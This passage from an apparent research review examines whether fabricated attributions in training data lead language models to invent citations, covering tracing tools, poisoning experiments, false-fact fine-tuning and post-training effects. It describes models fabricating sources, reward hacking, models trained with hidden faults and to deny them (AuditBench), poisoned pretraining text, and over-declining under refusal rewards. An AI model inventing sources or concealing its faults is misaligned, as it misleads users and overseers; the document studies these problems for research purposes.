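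*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) comes closest to tracing misattributed quotes. The researchers matched quotes in models' answers to web text and checked by hand who had said them. When asked for a news article about the founding of OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet credited Elon Musk with words that appear only in the company's founding statement. The true source was online, so the model seems to have attached the wrong speaker itself. This method can't trace a quote whose words are also invented, because there is no web text to match.

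For HALoGEN, Ravichander and colleagues asked models for papers that support false claims, such as that chloroquine can cure coronavirus, and looked up each title in Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. Of the 3,740 titles OLMo gave, 2,753 had no match. But the researchers did not search the training corpora for these titles, so it is unclear whether the package results extend to citations.

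A search of the training data would probably find far fewer invented paper titles than invented package names. An invented title is usually much longer than "my_class", and it has no legitimate use in a tutorial. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, models also rarely repeated the fabricated references from the original passages. Dolma is public, so it would be fairly easy to check whether the titles are rarer there.

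A search of the training data for invented names would have to allow for small variations. Harzing and Kroonenberg left out about a dozen citations of the Van der Geer article because those citations gave a newer year from Elsevier's template or omitted an author. A program that matched only the exact reference would miss them too.

A search for invented names would also have to use the model's training corpus, not today's web. Churilov's models invented 2,282 package names, and within about six months somebody had registered 25 of them. A later web search might wrongly suggest that the models had copied those 25 names. Invented references can also appear online after a chatbot produces them.

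### Better ways to trace text

Some work on "tracing" hallucinations doesn't involve training data. *HART* (Liang and Wang, 2026) matches false statements to evidence from Wikipedia and official websites, which can help someone correct an error but doesn't show where the model learned it.

An open tool called OLMoTrace does search the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it compares an answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train an OLMo model, including the post-training data. It relies on an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Passages with the same opening words are therefore next to each other, as in a dictionary, and the program can find a match without reading the whole corpus. It then works in five steps:

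1. Find the longest passages in the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, which tend to be long and contain rare words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage.
4. Merge passages that overlap.
5. Rank the documents by their relevance to the prompt and the answer.

This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer, but it is awkward for references because matching passages cannot continue past a full stop, and most references contain several. Even a perfectly copied reference would show up as separate pieces, and a user would have to check whether they all came from the same document.

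Merging causes the opposite problem. If one document contains the first half of an invented title and another contains the second half, and the halves overlap by a few words, the tool may highlight the whole title as a match. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a similar tool, SimpleTrace, that merges passages only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus.

Neither tool can find a source that the model has paraphrased. To test methods that might, *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) introduces FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about things that do not exist. The researchers further trained nine open models on the articles and on reworded versions, then asked them short questions about the content. Because the facts are invented, the researchers know which article should be the source of each answer.

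FakeWiki also includes "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and much of its wording but remove or change the facts needed to answer the questions. A tracing method that relies only on text similarity will rank them highly. A real corpus contains many documents like these, such as a page about a scientist that doesn't include the quote a model attributed to the scientist.

Li and colleagues counted how often a method's ten highest-ranked documents included a valid source. They averaged the results across the nine models and compared the best of eleven existing search methods with a ranking model they had trained for the task.

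| Type of question | Best existing method | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Question inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Indirect question | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average of all five types tested | 37.3% | 52.2% |

Even with a few thousand articles and a specially trained method, the right source was missing from the top ten almost half the time. Tracing is likely to be harder in a real corpus with billions of documents. FakeWiki also doesn't test the case that matters most for invented references, where no source exists, because each of its questions has one. A method that always returns ten documents would return ten for an invented paper too, so to be useful here it would need to detect when there is no source.

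A complete search would also have to cover text that never appears in a published dataset. According to *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), a model can memorize false answers it generated during post-training. Unless the developers save those answers, nobody can search them.

Even a perfect search would not show that a matching title in the corpus caused the model's output, because the model might have produced the title by combining common phrases. Some methods estimate how much each training document influenced an output, but Liu and colleagues consider that they require too much computation for trillions of tokens. Researchers can instead retrain a model with particular documents added or removed. They can also test versions saved at different points in pretraining to see whether a behaviour emerges as the model trains on more of the relevant text.

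*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) used saved versions of OLMo 2 to study models' statements about themselves. The training data included conversations with AI assistants, which the researchers thought might teach the behaviour they were measuring, but the behaviour did not increase in the base model over four trillion tokens. The researchers estimated how common the relevant phrases were from a corpus that only approximates OLMo 2's training data. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will adopt a behaviour just because its training data contains examples of it.

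## What happens when false text is added to training on purpose?

When researchers add false text to a model's training data, the model usually comes to favour those particular falsehoods, even if they make up a tiny share of the data. A few experiments have also produced a general habit of inventing citations or answering dishonestly. But these experiments used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, rather than adding false web pages to a pretraining corpus. Training on accurate text about unfamiliar subjects can also make a model invent things, so falsehood may not be the only cause.

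The ideal experiment described in the first section would vary only the share of fabricated attributions in a pretraining corpus, then measure how often invented sources appear in the model's output on other subjects. Several studies have carried out part of this experiment.

### Biased text in pretraining

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, which makes theirs the closest study on the training side. They wanted to know whether someone could bias future models by posting comments across the web, a few of which would get past the filters on training data. Their five models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The training data was ordinary web text plus a little text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna.

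The added text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens. For each pair of companies, it consisted of 40 short handwritten exchanges that gave different reasons for the same preference. The researchers used 20 further exchanges to test whether a model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured Citroen, for example, than to the same answer with the two names swapped. Base models trained without the added text did so 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the added text contributed.

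| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.1% | After instruction tuning, 0.1% | Share of the 0.1% shift retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

At the highest rate, base models of every size shifted by about 20 points. Instruction tuning, which is post-training on example answers, then removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models. None of those answers contained the biased text. At the two lower rates, the largest model kept about a fifth of its shift, but the remaining shift was only two or three points and could be partly due to chance.

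At the lowest rate, larger base models shifted more than smaller ones, but they aren't necessarily easier to influence. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest model's training data had 20 times as much text and 20 times as many copies of the biased exchanges as the smallest's. If each exchange was around 50 tokens long, it would have appeared about 13 times in the smallest model's data and 260 times in the largest's.

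The models had not seen the test exchanges, so they did more than repeat text verbatim. The result is closer to a false belief, though only about which of two companies is better. The experiment did not measure citations or any general habit. Some of the added text contained unsourced attributions, such as "Studies show that Pfizer recipients experience milder reactions", but Graf and colleagues do not report whether the models then wrote "studies show" more often on other subjects. The trend suggests that instruction tuning would remove most of the effect from a commercial model too, but this is an extrapolation, since even their largest model is tiny by current standards.

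### False facts and their consequences

A better test of belief is whether a model can answer questions about a falsehood it has read. For *A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying Memorization and Knowledge Acquisition*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write about invented events in the style of news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other web pages. They then trained existing base models further on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text.

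Conditions that led models to memorize documents verbatim did not always help them answer questions about the content. Models learned the facts worst from compact lists and better from varied documents. A model may therefore be more likely to treat an invented expert as real after training on many differently worded articles that mention the expert than after training on many copies of the same article. Some results also suggested that the models were learning general patterns in the invented material. If so, a correct answer doesn't prove that a model learned the specific fact.

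Even a model that always gives the false answer may not use it consistently. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on text with false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained copies on matching text with the true capitals for comparison. After 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital to the true one in 96% to 100% of direct tests.

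The researchers then used the models' answers in a guessing game. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers, and the questions overlap enough that one wrong answer does not change the result. If a model consistently treated Berlin as the capital of France, the rule would pick Berlin every time.

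The rule picked the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games, depending on the model. Those rates were 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points higher than after training on the true capitals. The first section defined a false belief as one that holds however the question is worded. By that standard, most of these models had learned to associate two names without acquiring much of a belief.

However, the false statements made all eight models play less accurately than their counterparts, by 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, and in most of the additional errors the rule picked a city that was neither the true capital nor the false one.

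Direct questions often failed to detect the damage. After training on 500 false statements per country, a model with 0.5 billion parameters still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its answers now led to the false capital instead of the true one. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge also showed no clear effect. A model with 9 billion parameters scored 0.3 points lower after training on false capitals than after training on true ones, a difference that chance could explain. This is mildly reassuring, since the false capitals apparently didn't make the model wrong about everything else, but the test can't show whether a model invents sources.

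Tian and Rizoiu also studied a false claim that had circulated online and is closer to a fabricated attribution. In January 2020, people posted on Facebook that police in New South Wales, Australia, had made over 180 arrests for arson during that season's bushfires. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained models on these posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

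Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Seven of the 15 gave the original number, 183. The others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for 183 would have missed 8 of the 15 answers.

In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Text that said "arrests for arson" led to claims of arson arrests in 58% of answers, even when it gave the number as 24. Text that gave the number as 183 but described charges instead of arrests led to no such claims. A model might similarly fail to reproduce the exact words of a fabricated quote but still report that the speaker held the view, and checks that search for the original words would not find this.

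Later training on the truth does not always undo the effect of training on false text. In one experiment, models that had trained on false capitals and then on true ones preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but picked it in only 10.8% of games, where picking at random would have scored 12.5%. Models that had never trained on the false capitals reached 88.4% after the same training on true ones.

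The failing models' yes-or-no answers had become almost random. They picked the false capitals in only 25 of 825 games, so they were not still repeating the falsehoods. When the false statements appeared alongside true ones, as they normally would on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%, with no consistent gap between models that had and had not seen the falsehoods. The near-total failure may therefore occur only when falsehoods completely replace the truth in training. The correction and wording experiments also used only one model each, with three runs per condition.

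### Training models to invent citations

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have hidden faults so that they could test methods for finding them. One of the 14 faults was inventing citations when a user asks for sources about AI safety.

Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to invent citations in two ways. First, they fine-tuned it on 3,000 conversations with a model that had been instructed to invent citations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. Separately, they fine-tuned it on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which an AI called PRISM-4 was found to invent citations. After this second kind of training, the model invented citations when the prompt identified it as PRISM-4.

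In 50 new scenarios, models from both methods showed the fault more often than the original Llama. Because the scenarios were new, this is evidence of a general habit, at least within AI safety. The result is more surprising for the documents, which described the habit instead of demonstrating it. Sheshadri and colleagues say that the documents were enough by themselves, but the rates they report don't isolate the documents' effect. Before this test, they had also trained all the models to deny their faults, and that training included 1,000 conversations that demonstrated the fault.

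In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested smaller versions of these models, based on Qwen3-14B, and kept only those that showed their fault on more than half of the relevant prompts and much more often than the original Qwen. The citation model met both conditions, which gives a rough idea of how strong the habit was. One prompt asked for the exact citation of a supposed 2019 paper by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that the user could not find. Another language model judged the answers from memory, so it may have counted some obscure real papers as inventions.

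Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned the citation model and the original Qwen on 200 examples of a subtler error. Each prompt contained a paper's title, year and authors and a request for a sentence introducing it. The answer added a wrong author. One answer listed the computer scientist Stuart Russell as a co-author of "Creating Friendly AI 1.0", which Yudkowsky wrote alone. When training could change only 10% to 20% of the adjustable parameters, the citation model learned this error more readily than the original Qwen.

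The two faults may therefore share an underlying habit. But the citation model had already received extra training on related conversations, which might have made it easier to change in this direction. It is also unknown whether the habit of adding authors spread to other works or tasks. The test prompt that Kane and colleagues print uses the same paper as their training example, but asks for a summer school course pack instead of a seminar reading sheet. A model could pass this test just by repeating Russell's name. They report no separate results for other papers, or for tasks in which the model has to find the reference itself.

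These experiments show that a few thousand examples can teach a model to invent citations, but the examples were mostly answers by an AI assistant, and the documents described how a particular AI behaves. A news article that quotes a nonexistent expert is neither an assistant's answer nor a description of an AI. A model might learn from such articles that some journalists invent experts without starting to do so in its own answers.

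### Can other falsehoods make a model dishonest?

False text might also lead to invented sources indirectly, by making a model less honest in general. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless falsehoods. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. For example, a mildly wrong trivia answer is that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, and one at the highest level is that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

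The researchers then asked unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, broadly those that express harmful aims or give harmful advice. For models trained on wrong maths, the share rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the highest. The models' internal activity also shifted in directions that the researchers associate with dishonesty and overconfidence.

Misalignment seems to depend on whether the model still represents the trained answer as false. After fine-tuning, the models wrote wrong answers but still gave the right ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. In a second experiment, the researchers taught each model one false version of a recent news event. The more strongly a model's internal activity still favoured the true version, the more misaligned answers it gave (r = 0.96). When the training answers came from a coherent story in which the false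 version was true, misalignment was lower for 11 of the 12 events.

If attributions work the same way, a plausible invented expert should do little harm of this kind. A model probably hasn't learned anything about the EFF's staff that would contradict a quote from Mikko Kopponen. A quote that contradicts what the model has learned about a famous person would be riskier. This is only a prediction, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test facts that were new to the model or measure citations. They also fine-tuned only on questions and answers, whereas a model in pretraining starts with no knowledge for a falsehood to contradict.

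Even a small share of bad examples in fine-tuning data can make a model less honest, though the effect varies between models. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that adding 1% of misaligned examples lowered honesty scores by more than 20%, but by only 8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that training on errors made models more dishonest on unrelated subjects, and that the effect weakened as the share of bad data fell. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o came close to the original's accuracy and safety only if at least 90% of their training data was correct.

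*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* also found that when little of the data was correct, subtle errors tended to be worse than obvious ones, which seems to contradict *Knowingly Wrong*. The topics may explain the difference, since they included health, law and finance, where a believable error can be more dangerous than an absurd one. The models may therefore have learned to give harmful advice as well as false answers.

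These percentages do not carry over to pretraining. A fine-tuning set is small, is used after the model has learned most of what it knows, and consists of examples of how the model should answer. One percent of it is therefore likely to affect the model's answers much more directly than one percent of a web crawl.

Training on false text can even make a model more faithful to its sources. Köksal, Aksitov and Chang (2023), in *Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer questions from passages that contradicted real-world facts. Each training answer accurately reported its passage, so the models had to use the passage instead of relying on memory. They became better at answering from supplied text, by up to 8.0% on a standard measure, and improved more than models trained on factual passages.

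### Accurate text that the model does not know

Fine-tuning on accurate text can also make a model invent facts. Suppose a training example asks what Darreus Hsiao studied and gives the answer "Dentistry". If the model has already learned about Hsiao, the example strengthens its use of a person's name to retrieve facts about them. If it has never encountered Hsiao, the name doesn't help it predict the answer, and the easiest way to fit the example is to make common subjects more likely for any name. The model may then favor common subjects even for people it has learned about.

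Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested this with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject. They first taught a base model the facts for 2,000 of these people. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of those 2,000 and kept the other half for testing. In some versions, they replaced all the questions on one attribute, such as the subject, with questions about the remaining 1,000 people, whom the model had not seen before.

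Although the new facts contradicted nothing the model had learned, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the people in the test. It also made more mistakes about other attributes and about real people and places. A few unfamiliar facts could cause severe damage if the training included no familiar facts of the same type.

After this training, the models relied less on the person's name when answering. When the researchers penalized changes in attention, the model made far fewer errors on the affected attribute, which supports the explanation above. Ending the training with familiar facts also helped, and when the last 20% of the data consisted of them, accuracy was almost as high as with only familiar facts.

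The errors spread mainly to tasks with similar wording. Accuracy fell by about 17% on reasoning tasks that shared most of their words with the training task but had a different meaning, and by about 7% on tasks with the same meaning but different words. References look much the same in every field, so a model that learns to invent them in one subject might easily do so in others. But Dang and colleagues did not test references. Most of their experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, although they confirmed the main results on models with up to 32 billion.

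Unfamiliar facts seem to cause similar problems in longer texts. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with fine-tuning on text that the model wrote itself about the same subjects. The researchers then asked the models about new subjects, split the answers into individual claims and checked what share of them the relevant Wikipedia text supported. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

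| Fine-tuning text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Model-written, random claims | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Model-written, claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Model-written, claims that the model's internal activity suggests are true | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

Across three models and three subjects, training on model-written claims that Wikipedia supports gave results 4 to 33 points better than training on Wikipedia text. The likely reason is that a model has already learned most of what it writes, whereas Wikipedia includes many facts the model hasn't learned. Accuracy can't explain the gap, because both kinds of text were accurate. Even random model-written claims, errors included, beat Wikipedia text in six of the nine combinations of model and subject. The first row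 is less comparable with the others, because fine-tuning also made the models write shorter answers and usually decline more often.

The two studies complicate any test of fabricated attributions, although neither trained a model from scratch, and in pretraining every fact is unfamiliar at first. A quote from a real but obscure economist may be as unfamiliar to a model as a quote from an invented one, and either could train the model to name people it has learned nothing about. If a model trained on quotes from invented experts went on to invent more sources, the cause could be that the quotes were unfamiliar rather than false. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to train a second model on genuine quotes from equally obscure people.

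## Does post-training matter more than the corpus?

Post-training probably matters more than the corpus for how often a model cites an invented source. In a large pre-registered study, post-trained models fabricated citations in several times as many answers as the base models they came from. But most of the base models seldom cited anything, and when they did, the answer often included an invented source too. Later training can also make a model invent less, if it rewards declining to answer or citing real works. None of these studies varied the corpus, so they can't show whether fabricated attributions in it contribute to the problem.

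A base model and the assistant that developers build from it share a pretraining corpus, so if the assistant invents more sources, the difference must come from post-training. But the comparison can't measure the corpus's own effect. If bad web pages had taught both models to invent sources, that effect would be present in both. The difference might also depend on the corpus as well as post-training, if post-training brings out a habit the model learned in pretraining.

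### Comparing models before and after post-training

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Zain Naboulsi made this comparison with twelve models that anyone can download, from three families: one based on OLMo 2 and two on different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Each family has a base model and three later versions, saved after training on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and at the end of post-training.

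The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, 100 questions concerned well-known works, 100 concerned obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 concerned works that do not exist. Every model answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers. The prompts were:

- the question alone
- the question and a request for at least two academic citations
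- the question and an instruction to admit uncertainty instead of guessing
- the question and a request for at least three detailed paragraphs, with no mention of sources

An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one fabricated citation. An answer without citations counted as not fabricated. On obscure works, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the last stage. Across all the questions, a request for citations had opposite effects on the two kinds of model:

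| Models | Question alone | Request for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The questions were about particular works, so models often cited something without being asked. By contrast, the ten models in Naser's audit gave no formal citations when the prompt did not ask for any.

A request for citations might also lead to longer answers, which have more room for invented sources. The fourth prompt, which tests this, raised the share of fabricated answers from post-trained models to about 45%, still 28 points below the share with the request for citations. Length therefore explains less than half of the increase.

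The exact percentages are uncertain. A program that looked up citations in databases agreed with hand labels on only 46% of a sample, so Naboulsi had a language model with web search re-examine the citations the program had not confirmed. A later check found that about four in five of the model's "fabricated" labels were correct. The check also found that 8 of 20 citations the databases had confirmed were fabricated, which led to a further correction. Without that correction, asking for citations raises the post-trained share from 31.7% to 57.2%, a smaller but still large increase. One person did all the hand labelling.

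Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure works. A model is unlikely to recall these works, but because a real source exists, an invented one looks especially plausible. If training rewards answers that merely look well sourced, the effect might be largest for such works.

The prediction failed. Each later stage multiplied the odds of a fabricated answer by about 2.4, and the extra factor for obscure works was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi then added three models from the original plan, which raised that chance to 83%. The extra factor for obscure works fell to 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01). Post-training seems to make models invent sources more often in general, not especially when a real source is hard to recall.

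### Base models that rarely cite

A model that never cites anything gets a perfect score in this study, and the original base models rarely cited anything. Only 5.3% of answers from the OLMo 2 base model had a citation. The results therefore don't show that post-training, rather than the corpus, creates the problem.

The paper does not give the share of citations that were fabricated at each stage. The last two columns show a rough estimate, based on the paper's totals, of what share of answers that cite sources include at least one fabricated citation. The estimate leaves out answers whose only citations could not be checked.

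| Family | Answers that cite: base | Answers that cite: final | Citing answers with a fabrication: base | Citing answers with a fabrication: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3% | 76.3% | 64% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 84.2% | 49% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% | 80.3% | 44% | 66% |

In the first two families, post-training made the models cite sources far more often, but the answers that cited sources remained about equally likely to contain an invented one. OLMo 2 averaged about 1.7 citations in these answers both before and after post-training, so the share of its citations that were invented probably changed little. The larger Llama's average rose from about 1.3 to 1.6, so its citations may have become slightly more reliable. Only the smaller Llama seems to have become less accurate. A larger share of its answers with citations contained an invented source, partly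 because each answer had more citations.

Base and post-trained models cited works in response to different questions and prompts, which weakens this comparison. Base models also often repeat the prompt, so some of their citations may be copies of a work named in the question. Even so, the estimate is strong evidence that base models are not careful about sources. They had already learned from the corpus to write plausible references without learning to get them right.

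The fall from 9.0% to 0.8% also comes mostly from the base model not answering. A base model may treat a question followed by formatting instructions as part of an exam paper, and might continue it with another question. A better test would give the base model an unfinished reference list, where the natural continuation is another reference.

One base model did fabricate more often when asked for citations. When Naboulsi added Qwen2.5-72B, the base version fabricated in 47.8% of answers to the question alone and 71.7% with the request for citations, much like a post-trained model. Even with Qwen2.5-72B included, the average for base models hardly changed, from 11.9% without the request to 10.1% with it, while the average for post-trained models rose from 35.2% to 74.9%.

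Naboulsi does not know why Qwen differs. Its developers may have included text written like an assistant's answers in the pretraining corpus. If so, a model can learn from its corpus both the form of a citation and the tendency to give one on request, and pretraining and post-training are less distinct than their names suggest.

### Why would post-training make models cite more?

Naboulsi's title refers to reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to represent. Raters may prefer answers with sources, and few will look up every reference. If training rewards a model for pleasing such raters, an invented reference that goes unchecked earns the same reward as a real one.

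To see whether a careless evaluator would favour post-trained answers, Naboulsi built a simple preference model that used four surface features: the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the authors and journals looked. It had no information about whether the cited works existed. Naboulsi trained it on answers from the Llama families and tested it on pairs of base and final answers from OLMo 2. It picked the final answer in 86% of pairs.

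Almost all of this preference came from the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the preference fell to 51.6%, with nearly all pairs tied, so there is no sign that convincing detail in the references played a part. An evaluator that rewards the number of citations would favour the models that fabricate more, but this result is not evidence that the people or reward models involved in training these assistants judged answers this way.

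Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that the way language models are tested encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore never lowers a model's score, and a model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from declining. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave at most partial credit. Developers who use these scores to choose training methods will tend to produce models that guess.

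For example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question in a test called SimpleQA and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of their argument.

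They propose that tests should penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a model that is right with probability *p* can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

from answering. This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 75%, an error costs 3 points, so a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.

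The researchers tested how scoring affects the results of a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. The method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When one point was deducted for each error, the method raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. When the scoring rule was also included in the question, the method improved the score with or without a penalty, because the model could adjust how often it declined.

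The incentive to invent citations could be stronger than the incentive to guess facts. A model that is 10% sure of a reference gains 0.1 points on average if somebody checks it, but a full point every time if nobody does. But this is an argument about what training could reward, and the timing of the increase in Naboulsi's study fits it only partly.

Most of the increase in the odds of a fabricated answer came before any preference or reward training. The odds were about 10 times as high as in base models after training on example answers, and 17 times as high after preference training. The last stage did not raise them further. Training on example answers uses the same kind of prediction as pretraining and gives the model no score to exploit, although developers may have chosen the examples for qualities such as having many sources.

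Ordinary instruction following could explain most of this. A model learns from the examples to do what the user asks, and if it can't recall a suitable reference, it complies by making one up. The results for well-known works fit this explanation. Across all twelve models, asking for citations raised the share of fabricated answers about these works from 16% to 45%, while asking for a longer answer did not raise it. The prompt required at least two citations, so a model that recalled the right work may have had to invent a second.

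An answer with more citations is also more likely to contain at least one fabrication. If half of a model's citations are fabricated, independently of one another, an answer with one citation has a 50% chance of containing a fabrication and an answer with two has a 75% chance. In the analysis with fifteen models, adjusting for the number of citations greatly reduced but did not eliminate the gap between base and post-trained models' responses to the request. Naboulsi acknowledges that the length test cannot distinguish reward hacking from instruction following.

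The example answers might also teach fabrication directly. If another model wrote some of them, they could contain invented references, which would add bad text to the post-training data. Even accurate references could do harm if the model had not learned them in pretraining, as in the experiments by Dang and colleagues described in the previous section. Naboulsi tested neither possibility.

The evidence favours a combined explanation. The corpus teaches a model what a citation looks like but gives it too little knowledge to produce the right one every time, which fits Kalai and Vempala's proof that prediction alone leads to some invention. Post-training then makes the model attempt citations much more often. This explains why the share of all answers containing a fabrication rose steeply while the share among answers with citations stayed level in two model families. It explains the results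 for the smaller Llama and the Qwen base model less well.

Models' tendency to attempt an answer is also easy to change, at least in part. The prompt that told models to admit uncertainty reduced the share of fabricated answers from 29% to 8% for obscure works and from 55% to 14% for nonexistent works, averaged over base and post-trained models. Such a large effect from one sentence suggests that the models were able to do something other than invent answers.

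However, the combined explanation neither requires false text in the corpus nor rules out a contribution from it. To measure that contribution, researchers would need to pretrain two models with fabricated attributions and two without. They would then post-train one model from each pair. If the false text created a habit that appeared only after post-training, comparing the base models would miss it. Graf and colleagues used a similar design for text that favoured particular companies, and found that post-training weakened the effect of the corpus. Post-training might not weaken a habit of answering requests with invented sources, because it encourages models to answer requests.

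### Rewarding models that decline to answer

Some researchers have varied the reward used in training, which Naboulsi's study did not do, but most of them measured factual answers instead of citations. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with two rewards. Both gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for an error, but one also gave −1 for declining to answer, while the other gave 0.

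The training method generates several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer and one "I don't know". Under the first reward, both score −1, so training favors neither. Under the second, declining scores higher and becomes more likely. If the model also gives a correct answer, that answer scores highest, so training still favors answering when the model can.

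A fixed reward for declining can make a model decline too often. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that early in training, most of the groups of responses that affect how often a model declines contain only errors and refusals. Declining always earns the highest reward in these groups, so a model may learn to decline everything before it learns to answer better.

Their alternative reward depends on what the model can do. If at least one answer in the group is correct, errors and refusals each lose a point. If none is correct, refusals earn a point. They first train the model on part of the data with a reward for correct answers alone, so that it improves its answers before it learns when to decline. The table compares these rewards for Llama 3.1 8B without access to a search tool.

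| Study and reward | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Wei and colleagues: correct answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Wei and colleagues: errors score below declining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Gao and colleagues: before this training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Gao and colleagues: correct answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
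| Gao and colleagues: errors score below declining | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Gao and colleagues: adaptive reward | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

The figures from Wei and colleagues are averages over four sets of questions, and those from Gao and colleagues are for one set, so the two are not directly comparable. In both studies, rewarding only correct answers eliminated refusals, which is consistent with the incentive argument. But it did not always increase errors. In the study by Gao and colleagues, accuracy rose so much that errors fell from 55.3% to 43.7%.

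With the adaptive reward, the model kept most of the reduction in errors and gave more correct answers than it had before. The adaptive reward's advantage over the fixed one came partly from the model declining fewer questions, so it also made more errors, 16.7% compared with 11.5%. Which reward is better depends on how much harm an error does.

Other work in 2026 supports this approach, with smaller or less certain gains. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for declining based on the outcomes of the model's several answers to the same question. This beat a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 tests of whether models decline appropriately, though it did not reduce accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" can reduce errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly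 in larger models.

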